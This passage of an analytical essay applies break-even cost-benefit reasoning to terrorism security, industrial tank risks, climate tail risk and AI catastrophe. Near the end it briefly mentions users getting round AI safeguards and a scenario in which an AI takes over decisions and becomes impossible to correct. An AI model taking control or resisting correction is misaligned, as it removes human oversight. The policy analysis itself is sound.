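Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive in almost every realistic case. They wanted officials to test each measure separately, and didn't claim that every one was wasteful.

In 2014 they repeated the argument counting only lives saved, with a newer spending figure of $100 billion a year. If society values preventing a terrorist killing at $14 million, twice the ordinary figure because people dread terrorism more, the spending must save about 7,000 lives a year to break even. The Los Angeles police cost $1.3 billion a year and would need to save about 185 lives at $7 million each. The city has around 300 homicides and a similar number of road deaths a year, and it is easy to believe that there would be 185 more deaths without police.

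### Air marshals, armed pilots and a cheap barrier

Stewart and Mueller's study of aviation is a more useful test because it compares several ways to prevent the same attack, in which hijackers seize an airliner and crash it into a building, as in 2001. An attack on the scale of the Pentagon crash might cost $10 billion, and one like a single World Trade Center crash $100 billion. Stewart and Mueller assumed a cost of $50 billion.

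To find out what each measure adds, they first estimated how many hijackers the rest of the system would stop. They assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding had a 10% chance of catching the attackers, so 31% (0.9¹¹) would get on the plane. They assumed that passengers would stop 5% of these, the crew 10% of those still left, other police officers on board 1% of the rest, and the reinforced cockpit door 75% of the remainder. About 6.6% of all attempts would still succeed.

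They then added three measures, one at a time. A second barrier, which the crew pulls across whenever a pilot opens the cockpit door, stops 75% of the remaining attempts. Armed pilots stop 25%, because about a quarter of flights would have one. Air marshals stop 10%. They are reportedly on fewer than 5% of flights, but Stewart and Mueller doubled this figure because marshals favour flights that look risky.

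| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of all attempts it stops | Break-even number of attempts | Break-even number of hijackings that all other security would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 every 200 years | 1 every 2,800 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 1 every 50 years | 1 every 570 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year | 1 every 4 years |

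Stewart and Mueller report the figures in the fourth column as "otherwise successful" attacks. That description fits only if there were no other security, because they measure each benefit as a share of all attempts. The last column applies the same assumptions to hijackings that the rest of the system would fail to stop. Marshals have a 10% chance of averting a $50 billion loss from each such hijacking, an expected benefit of $5 billion. They cost $1.2 billion a year, so they break even if there is one such hijacking about every four years.

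Reading 2.4 a year as the number of hijackings that would succeed without marshals therefore makes the case against marshals look about ten times stronger than it is. The case is still strong. Stewart and Mueller note that hijacking attempts aren't happening on anything like this scale, and the other two measures do more for a small fraction of the price.

Marshals are even harder to justify once the cheap measures are in place. Stewart and Mueller imagine fitting the barriers, doubling the armed pilots' budget and cutting the marshals' budget by three quarters. This would cost $357.5 million a year and stop 5.8% of all attempts. Keeping every marshal would raise that to 5.9% and cost another $900 million, which would be worthwhile only if there were at least 18 attempts a year.

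These results depend on assumed percentages, which Stewart and Mueller call uncertain and subjective. They tried many alternatives. In its worst case, the second barrier breaks even at one attempt every 22 years. In the best case for marshals, where the loss is $200 billion and they stop 2% of all attempts, they break even at about one attempt every three years.

The multiplication also assumes that each layer of security works or fails independently. A study of cockpit security found that a trained team could rush the flight deck within seconds of a pilot opening the door. Passengers would have no time to react, and the reinforced door might protect the hijackers once they were inside. Several layers would fail together, so more than 6.6% of such attempts might succeed. This strengthens the case for the second barrier, which is meant to stop this kind of attack. It strengthens the case for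 the marshals less, because they might not react in time either.

### Did security keep the number of attacks low?

A defender of the spending can reply that attacks are rare because the security works. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would be without it.

Mueller and Stewart answer that most plots uncovered after 2001 were crude, and that even if all had succeeded, they would have done far too little damage. They also quote Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, who thought the important successes had come from capabilities that existed before 2001. But uncovered plots don't show how many people never started plotting because they expected to fail.

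A better test is to use their own figures to count the bombings that would still succeed. If 1,667 small bombings were attempted each year, enough for the spending to break even, 5% of them, or 83, would succeed. Americans would notice 83 bombings a year on the scale planned for Times Square. If only one succeeds each year, the new spending must stop at least 750 others to break even. That would make it about 99.9% effective, and deterrence on that scale isn't credible.

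The same test is much less conclusive for attacks like those of 2001. At the break-even point, one would succeed every 24 years despite the full system, so a decade without one is consistent with that rate. The years before 2001 are more informative, because the country then had only the older protection. On Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, an attack of that size should have succeeded at least once every two or three years, but it happened only once. To justify the spending on these grounds, a defender would have to argue that the threat grew enormously after 2001. Many people believed this at the time. New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of similar attacks over many years.

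### Fear and other indirect losses

Much of the damage from terrorism comes from people's reactions. Stewart and Mueller's upper estimate of the losses from the 2001 attacks is $200 billion. About $20 billion of that is the value of the lives lost, $30 billion is physical damage and clean-up, and the rest is lost economic output. An analysis that counts only insured losses, as the border study does, could therefore miss most of the cost of a major attack.

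Mueller and Stewart's larger figures include these losses, so their result doesn't depend on leaving them out. For the extra spending to pay for itself by stopping one attack a year, that attack would have to cost $75 billion. A small bombing would reach that figure only if its indirect losses were hundreds of times its direct damage.

They also argue that governments can limit such losses by reacting calmly. They cite presidents who responded to deadly attacks with police work or by withdrawing troops and suffered no obvious political damage. Restraint can avoid the cost of an unnecessary war, but it has less effect on losses from passengers who decide for themselves to stop flying.

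Security has indirect costs too. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays caused about 500 extra road deaths a year because people drove instead of flying. They value these deaths at $3.2 billion, which isn't included in the $75 billion. The comparison would be fairer if analysts included indirect effects on both sides. Participants in RAND's workshop wanted more research on how fear changes behaviour and harms mental health.

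### Nuclear attacks

The strongest case for heavy spending is an attack so destructive that preventing one would pay for decades of security. The break-even result then depends almost entirely on the assumed loss. The table shows how rarely the border rule would have to prevent a nuclear detonation to cover its cost of $425 million a year.

| Source of the estimate | Loss from one detonation | The rule must prevent one every |
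|---|---|---|
| Insurers' model, lowest scenario | $2 billion | 5 years |
| Insurers' model, average | $42 billion | 100 years |
| Insurers' model, highest scenario | $625 billion | 1,500 years |
| Mueller and Stewart, central New York | $5 trillion | 12,000 years |

The estimates assume different attacks and count different losses. The insurers' model covers smaller weapons, many locations and only the losses insurers would pay for. Mueller and Stewart imagine a larger weapon in one of the busiest places in the country and include the wider economic damage. An official who wanted to approve the rule could use the last row to justify it, while an opponent could use the first row to argue against it.

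On paper, the $5 trillion figure could also justify the whole $75 billion a year, if the spending prevented one attack that costly every 67 years. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone this worried about nuclear terrorism should fund measures specifically against it. Most homeland security money goes on much smaller threats, such as bombs set off by amateurs, and does little to stop anyone from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

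The reply is a convincing objection to the overall budget, but it makes a narrower programme look very attractive. A $1 billion programme to secure nuclear material that halved the chance of the New York attack would break even if that chance was otherwise 1 in 2,500 a year. Mueller and Stewart's case against general spending is therefore no reason to neglect the rarest and worst attacks, if there is evidence that a particular programme would make them less likely.

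LaTourrette and Willis share van Dantzig's doubt about relying on averages when a single disaster could be ruinous. If the damage would be catastrophic or irreversible, they think officials may be justified in paying to limit the worst possible outcome even when the payment fails a break-even test. They don't say how much extra officials should pay.

### What the results left officials to decide

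The figures come closest to settling a decision when one measure is nearly as effective as another and costs much less. An official who rejects Stewart and Mueller's view of the threat still has little reason to spend $900 million a year on the last tenth of a percentage point of protection against hijackings. More frequent attacks would raise the value of the barriers and armed pilots as well as that of the marshals.

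The border study could similarly have helped with the details of the rule. Exempting children under 16 lowered the rule's cost from $420 million to $360 million a year. To be worth the extra $60 million, requiring documents from those children would have had to remove a further 1.2% to 2.2% of the country's total terrorism risk. That seems unlikely, and CBP's preferred version included the exemption.

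The choice of documents was less clear. Accepting only passports would have cost $320 million a year, $40 million less than also accepting the two kinds of card. The cards would have had to remove another 0.8% to 1.5% of the risk to justify the extra $40 million on security grounds. LaTourrette and Willis did not estimate how well either version would work, so we can't tell from their figures which was better.

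They also could not show whether to have the rule at all. Congress had already demanded a plan, and an official defending the resulting rule had to believe that checking papers would cut the country's terrorism risk by about 10%. Anyone who expected a reduction closer to 1% should have opposed the rule, unless the threat was far greater than the insurers' experts believed.

Officials are also penalized more for spending too little on security than for spending too much. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows's observation that a politician who supports more security can never be proven wrong. If no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of them. A politician who cuts the air marshals' budget will get the blame for the next hijacking, even if no marshal would have been on the plane.

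## Why do the calculations give broad ranges instead of sharp lines?

Plausible changes to the inputs of RAND's border study moved the critical risk reduction from 3.5% to 35%, and Raman and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI. In a report developed from a November 2024 draft by Barrett and colleagues, they warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest "a very broad plausible range" when a company needs a specific threshold. They don't say how broad the range might be, but a short calculation gives an idea.

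### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Suppose the town council's engineers estimate the chance of a large release from the second tank by multiplying three numbers. They expect ten pressure surges a year. They think the relief system will fail in 1 surge out of 1,000, and that the tank wall will give way in 1 out of 1,000 of those failures.

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 in a million per year

The engineers are 90% confident that each number is right to within a factor of 10 either way, so there could be anywhere from one to a hundred surges a year. If all three numbers were too low by a factor of 10, the answer would be too low by a factor of 1,000. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because an overestimate of one number will often offset an underestimate of another.

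To combine the errors, analysts often assume that each number is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Being ten times too high is then as likely as being ten times too low. Independent errors on a logarithmic scale add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Each error here is one power of ten, so together they come to √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.73 powers of ten:

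10^1.73 ≈ 54

The 90% range for the tank therefore runs from 0.19 to 540 in a million a year, a factor of nearly 3,000. The council had two break-even points. Below 6 in a million, the valve costs more than it saves, and above 94 in a million, the tank does more harm than good even with the valve. On the engineers' figures, there is about a 42% chance the true value is below the first point, an 18% chance it is above the second, and just over a 40% chance it is in between.

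Better data on one number helps less than the council might hope. If the engineers counted the surges exactly, the answer would still be uncertain by a factor of 26 either way, because the other two numbers would be as uncertain as before. Calculations with more uncertain numbers give wider ranges. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) lists seven uncertain links between today's climate policies and their effect on people's welfare. Seven numbers as uncertain as the engineers' would give an answer uncertain by a factor of about 440 either way. These ranges all assume that errors in the numbers partly offset one another. If the same optimism affected all three of the engineers' numbers, their errors would no longer do so, and the range could approach a factor of 1,000 either way.

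Some formulas widen uncertainty more than multiplication does. Climate scientists estimate the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify it. Weitzman added 0.067 to g to allow for greenhouse gases that warmer soils would release. This small change raises a 3°C estimate to 3.6°C, but a 10°C estimate to 22.6°C.

### Facts and value choices

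The council could narrow its range by counting surges and testing relief systems. Researchers can also measure how often an inspector catches a false document or how much a dike reduces flooding. But other inputs depend on what people value, which testing a tank can't determine.

The discount rate is one reason the ranges are broad. Suppose a $1 billion measure would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise cause a $1 trillion loss 200 years from now. At a discount rate of 1%, that loss is equivalent to about $137 billion today, so the measure is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is at least 0.7%. At 4%, the loss is equivalent to only $390 million, and the measure isn't worth buying even if the catastrophe is certain. Data on economic growth can inform the choice of rate, but not how much weight to give people who haven't been born.

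The choice of whose losses to count, and which kinds, can matter even more. Kent's limit on the risk of destroying the Earth fell from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year when he counted future lives. Raman and colleagues observe that people may tolerate different levels of risk if harm is measured by quality of life instead of deaths. They also note that a rich country could afford to repair damage that would be a catastrophe for a poor one. Analysts also have to choose how much risk aversion to assume, since someone who especially dislikes large losses will pay more than the expected loss to avoid one.

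If an analyst combines these choices with measurement errors in a single range, readers can't tell whether more research would narrow it, because half of its width might come from the discount rate. It is better to give a separate range for each defensible set of values, so that officials can see whether they disagree about the tank or about what they owe their descendants.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

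A range also includes only the doubts that the analysts thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let r be the probability that a safety report gives, e the chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and q the probability of catastrophe if it does. Then:

Overall probability = r(1 − e) + qe

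Suppose r is 1 in a billion, and e and q are both 1 in 1,000. The second term is then 1 in a million, so the overall probability is about 1,000 times the reported figure. If r were 10%, the same values of e and q would barely change the result, so model error matters most when the reported probability is very small.

Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic value for e. They cite a study's estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Experts can also calculate correctly from a faulty model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

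The CERN panel's argument about strangelets had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far greater than the panel's bound of 2 in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues report that the argument did have a flaw. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound, below 10⁻¹² a year, was lower than the original, but it relied on a complex model of how planets form, which might also be wrong.

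Ord and colleagues then considered CERN's Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, the chance of destroying the Earth and its 6.5 billion people had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They found no argument in the report for a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the safety analysis had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure is irrelevant if the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw (qe) is dozens of powers of ten larger.

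Doubt about an argument could in principle lower or raise the estimate, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has much more room to rise than to fall. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is about 1 in 10 million.

Analysts can reduce e by giving several independent arguments. The collider's safety report argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. They aren't fully independent, since all three use current physics, but together they are much stronger than any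 one alone. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

Nobody has good data on e or q for a new danger, so the correction replaces a small, precise estimate with a larger, less certain one. The correction also limits which thresholds a regulator can enforce. To show that an experiment meets Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, physicists would have to show that qe is below 10⁻¹⁵, and no safety report is that reliable.

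### Rare losses that dominate the average

The second tank's central estimate of 10 in a million is as likely to be too high as too low. But expected loss depends on the mean, which is about 190 in a million, or 19 times higher. The mean is higher because the engineers' range is lopsided, so an error by a factor of 50 on the high side raises the average far more than the same error on the low side lowers it.

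Nearly four-fifths of that mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities. If the engineers discard those as too speculative, the mean drops to about 43 in a million, and the tank that failed before now passes with a valve. The decision therefore depends mainly on the part of the range they know least about.

Weitzman studied this problem in its most extreme form. He calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up to be sure of having one more unit of consumption in the distant future. It proceeds in five steps:

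1. People value an extra dollar more when they are poor. Weitzman assumes that its value is proportional to 1 ÷ c^η, where c is consumption compared with today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's.
2. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and the analyst knows how wide the curve is. Terrible outcomes then become rarer faster than the value of a dollar rises, so the average value is finite.
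3. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this replaces the bell curve with a Student's t distribution. The two look almost identical in the middle, but the second has much fatter tails.
4. Each further step down in the logarithm of consumption now multiplies the value of a dollar by the same amount, while reducing the probability by a smaller and smaller proportion. Eventually the rising value outweighs the falling probability, and the average is infinite. More observations delay this point but never remove it.
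5. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. The average is then finite, but it grows without limit as that payment grows.

He models the payment on the value of a statistical life. Let V be the value of avoiding the end of civilisation, expressed per person as a multiple of today's consumption, and let p be the probability of that catastrophe. With η = 2, his assumptions imply:

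Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk = pV ÷ (1 + pV)

In Weitzman's example, p is 0.5% and V is 1,000, so people should give up 83% of their consumption. The share falls to 33% if V is 100, roughly the figure for an individual life, and rises to 98% if V is 10,000. Weitzman thinks civilisation must be worth more than 100, but he can't say how much more. His theorem therefore makes the answer depend on V instead of the tail, and nobody can measure either.

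#### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees that extreme events can dominate a calculation, but finds "no loaded gun" showing that the dismal theorem applies to climate change. He compares the problem with writing a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a century might forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. If they also consider rarer earthquakes, that distance may increase and then settle. Under the dismal theorem, it would instead keep growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and beyond, so there would be no best distance.

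Nordhaus shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make expected harm infinite. In one of his examples, each further tenfold fall in consumption is about 32 times as harmful as the last but 316 times less likely, so it adds only a tenth as much to expected harm, and the total stays finite. In another, with greater risk aversion and a fatter tail, each tenfold fall is 316 times as harmful but only 100 times less likely, so it adds about three times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's tail is fatter than either because he applies the t distribution to the logarithm of consumption.

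He also objects that, without a minimum level of consumption, the assumption about risk implies that a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10 to the power of minus one million. Weitzman's minimum avoids this absurd result, but only by introducing V.

The theorem concerns how bad a danger is, and Nordhaus notes that it leaves out policies for reducing that danger. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. Break-even analysis already allows for this if R, the share of the risk that a measure removes, reflects the measure's effect on the worst cases. An analyst who multiplies an enormous total loss by a measure's success against ordinary accidents will make the measure look far too valuable.

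Finally, Nordhaus argues that records of the ancient climate put a secure, though fairly high, upper bound on warming. He also examined two databases of past collapses in consumption and found that their tails weren't fat enough for the theorem to apply. That finding is reasonable evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about the climate, since Weitzman's concern is that nobody has ever observed such a large and sudden release of greenhouse gases.

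*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) had responded to an earlier round of the dispute. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas don't depend on believing in infinite losses. An analyst can move the cut-off for extreme outcomes and see whether the decision changes, as it did for the second tank. If it does, officials should know that the decision depends on the cut-off.

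### When a wide range is enough

Even the engineers' wide range can sometimes settle a decision. Suppose an alarm costing $500 a year would halve the chance of a release from the second tank. It breaks even if that chance is 0.1 in a million, which is below the 90% range, so anyone who builds the tank should fit the alarm. An equally effective containment dome costing $100 million a year breaks even at 20,000 in a million, far above the range, so nobody should build it. Only the tank and the $30,000 valve have break-even points inside the range.

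*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers usually have to work with rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to consult and had to rely partly on expert judgement. When a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options and needs justifying with the same rough probabilities as the others.

A 90% range leaves out the top 5% of possibilities, which can determine the mean. If the engineers had multiplied six numbers instead of three, each as uncertain as before, the mean would be above the top of the 90% range. A break-even point could then be above the whole range but below the mean. When the whole range is on one side of the break-even point, an analyst should check that the mean is on that side too before relying on the range.

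### When the range straddles the limit

For the second tank with its valve, the limit is 94 in a million and the range runs from well below that to well above it, so the council needs a rule for choosing which figure to compare with the limit. The table shows what four rules would imply, first with the engineers' original estimates and then if they count the surges and find exactly ten a year.

| Figure compared with the limit of 94 in a million | Original estimates | After counting surges |
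|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10: allow | 10: allow |
| Central estimate with a tenfold safety margin | 100: refuse | 100: refuse |
| Mean | 190: refuse | 71: allow |
| Top of the 90% range | 540: refuse | 260: refuse |

The central estimate is a poor guide because it doesn't account for how bad things will be if the engineers are wrong. Farber similarly criticized officials who ask only whether a risk is probably below the break-even point.

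#### The mean or the upper limit

Raman and colleagues suggest that AI developers compare either the mean or the upper end of a confidence interval with their threshold. The interval comes from experiments on uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone compared with existing sources such as the internet. Suppose a developer won't accept an uplift of more than 10 percentage points in novices' success at planning an attack, and an experiment finds an uplift of 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13. The model passes if the developer uses the mean but fails if the developer uses the upper end. When an interval overlaps the threshold like this, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample. Four times as many participants would halve the width of the interval, and if the mean stayed at 6, the upper end would fall to 9.5 and the model would pass both tests.

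Testing the mean follows directly from cost-benefit analysis. But van Dantzig's doubt about relying on averages for rare disasters also applies here, and the mean depends on a tail that may be mostly guesswork. Testing the upper limit gives more protection to people who would bear an irreversible loss without sharing the profit. It would also forbid many activities that are worth their risks, and a regulator who uses it has to justify choosing 95% confidence over 90% or 99%, which would give different answers.

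The upper limit also gives a company a reason to report a narrow range. Koessler and colleagues warn that any risk threshold may encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require more varied, external assessors. A company could also split a risk into several events and ask each assessor about only one, so that it is harder for anyone to adjust an answer to fit the limit.

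#### A safety margin

A safety margin is simpler because the regulator needs only a central estimate and a stricter limit. Raman and colleagues favour conservative thresholds partly because users can often get round an AI model's safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model and nobody can recall it. If a developer plans to do this, Raman and colleagues suggest a capability threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

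The size of the margin is hard to justify on its own. For the tank, a margin of 19 is equivalent to testing the mean, and a margin of 54 to testing the upper limit. After the engineers count the surges, these margins shrink to 7 and 26. A regulator who fixes the margin at ten gives the engineers no credit for what they learned. Adding a tenfold margin to an upper limit counts the same uncertainty twice, unless the margin is meant to cover model error that the range leaves out.

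#### The least bad worst case

When nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Officials can then compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. According to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), Sunstein has argued that regulators must allow for Knightian uncertainty because some of it will always remain.

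Maximin is most persuasive when one option could end in disaster, the other couldn't, and avoiding the disaster costs little. It doesn't settle the case of the tank, because the existing plant could already have a large release that kills 1,000 people. The worst case is therefore much the same whether the council allows the second tank or refuses it. Maximin also ignores likelihood. Critics of worst-case reasoning use "Pascal's mugging" to mean the worry that anyone could block an activity by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil, for example, could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Officials who use maximin could likewise require a plausible mechanism before they count a worst case.

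#### Paying for more information

More information is worth buying if it could change the decision and costs less than the expected improvement. On the original estimates, a council that tests the mean refuses the tank. If the engineers count the surges first, they have a 58% chance of finding fewer than about 13 a year, few enough for the tank to pass with its valve. Averaged over all possible results, including those that leave the refusal in place, the count is worth about $160,000 a year. A study would be worth almost nothing for the alarm, because hardly any result would change the decision.

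Analysts can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe by counting past cases when there are none. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for frontier AI, analysts not only lack probabilities but also can't list everything that might go wrong. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

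Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that repeating this process can give better estimates than relying on past events alone. They haven't tested it on real forecasts, and the underwriters' figures would still be judgements. But a detailed scenario at least lets critics dispute a particular step, and it may reveal safeguards nobody had considered.

The council also has to decide what to do while it waits for better evidence. Delaying the tank costs its owner up to $500,000 a year, but nobody could undo a release, so there is a good case for refusing permission until the engineers have finished. If the tank were already in use, delay would leave the residents exposed, so there would be a good case for fitting the valve first and counting the surges afterwards.

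## How much AI extinction risk would cost-benefit reasoning accept?

Suppose AI brings the world $1 trillion a year in benefits and has some chance each year of killing everyone. The B ÷ L rule gives a limit on that chance. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so:

$10¹² ÷ (8 × 10⁹ × $10⁷) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 80,000 a year

For each person, the trade looks ordinary. An equal share of the benefit is $125 a year, which matches the cost of a 1 in 80,000 annual chance of death at $10 million per statistical life. An individual risk of that size is within HSE's tolerable band, but it also means 100,000 expected deaths a year. Under the test that Kent applied to the RHIC collider, a government would have to be willing to license a technology that was certain to kill that many people every year. Roads kill more, but few people would defend a new technology that killed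 100,000 people a year.

### Where the simple sum breaks down

The value of a statistical life can't be scaled up indefinitely. A resident of the imaginary town who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and hardly anyone has $10 million. The total of $80 quadrillion is roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it.

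The rule also gives absurd results when the benefit is very large. If AI raised every person's income by $10 million a year, B would equal L, and the rule would permit certain extinction within the year. The amount people can pay for safety is limited by what they own, but they can refuse any sum offered for accepting a danger, and money is no use to them if they die.

The $10 million figure is also American, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the average person in the world consumes $10,000 a year, the same multiple gives $1.8 million per life. The limit then loosens to 1 in 14,400, but only because poorer people can't pay as much for safety.

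Finally, the B ÷ L rule values every dollar equally, but an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and AI might make everyone much richer. Economists who study extinction risk therefore compare people's welfare with and without AI instead of putting a fixed price on each life.

### Trading survival for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple, v, of a person's annual consumption. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left and a value of statistical life of $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

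Suppose another year of running the AI permanently raises consumption by a fraction g and carries an extinction risk of δ. The extra year is worth having if:

δ × v < g

With growth of 10%, the limit on δ is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. This is more than 1,000 times higher than 1 in 80,000 because the benefit is so much larger, but the reasoning is much the same. An extra $4,000 a year for 40 years is worth $160,000, which is 1.6% of $10 million.

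As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar benefits them less. Society should stop the AI when v reaches g ÷ δ. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which Weitzman called η. The table shows Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

| Risk aversion (η) | Time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
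|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society, whatever its risk aversion, should never start the AI, because the value of a year of life is already above the stopping point of 5. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and experts can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The limit also differs between people. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept up to 0.8%. A single worldwide limit would be too strict for some people and too loose for others, even if everyone shared equally in the growth.

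### Why unlimited wealth may not justify much risk

When η is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. With η = 2 and Jones's figures, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times that, and its value approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Unlimited wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, which isn't worth a large chance of extinction.

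With η = 1, the value of a year is 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, so each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 and the value has no upper limit. Infinite consumption would therefore justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

In his second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may halve. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

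| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so longer lives justify accepting far more risk than greater wealth does. If η is 2 or 3, most of the benefit that could justify a dangerous AI comes from curing diseases.

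This result assumes that, without AI, the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If conventional medicine would eventually halve it anyway, AI would only make that happen sooner, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29% back towards 4.9%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, and that view would lower all these limits.

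### A much stricter calculation

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that can do every economically valuable job better than humans. They divide the route to extinction into four uncertain steps. Such an AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change, with probability p₄. Then:

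Probability of doom = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If the probability of each step is 50%, the extinction risk is 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so instead of predicting the risk, they ask how much of it a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would tolerate. The planner's alternative is a world where humans stay in charge, consumption grows at 1.75% a year, and AI poses no extinction risk.

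Their baseline assumes risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year under AI. The planner would then allow the AI to take over only on these conditions:

- If extinction would come immediately or not at all, its probability must be below 0.28%. One passage in the paper has 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the summary both give 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain, it must be at least 196 years away.
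- If there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the chance that the AI can't be corrected and kills everyone after 50 years must be below 1.2%.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, no takeover is acceptable. If the yearly risk rises but levels off, it must level off below about 1 in 11,000.

These limits depend heavily on risk aversion (η). With η = 1, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With η = 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. With η = 0.7, any chance short of certainty is acceptable, because the benefits are infinite.

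At the baseline risk aversion of η = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. This conflicts with their statement that a more patient planner would accept more immediate risk because a longer period of prosperity counts for more, though the statement does hold in their results for η = 1.

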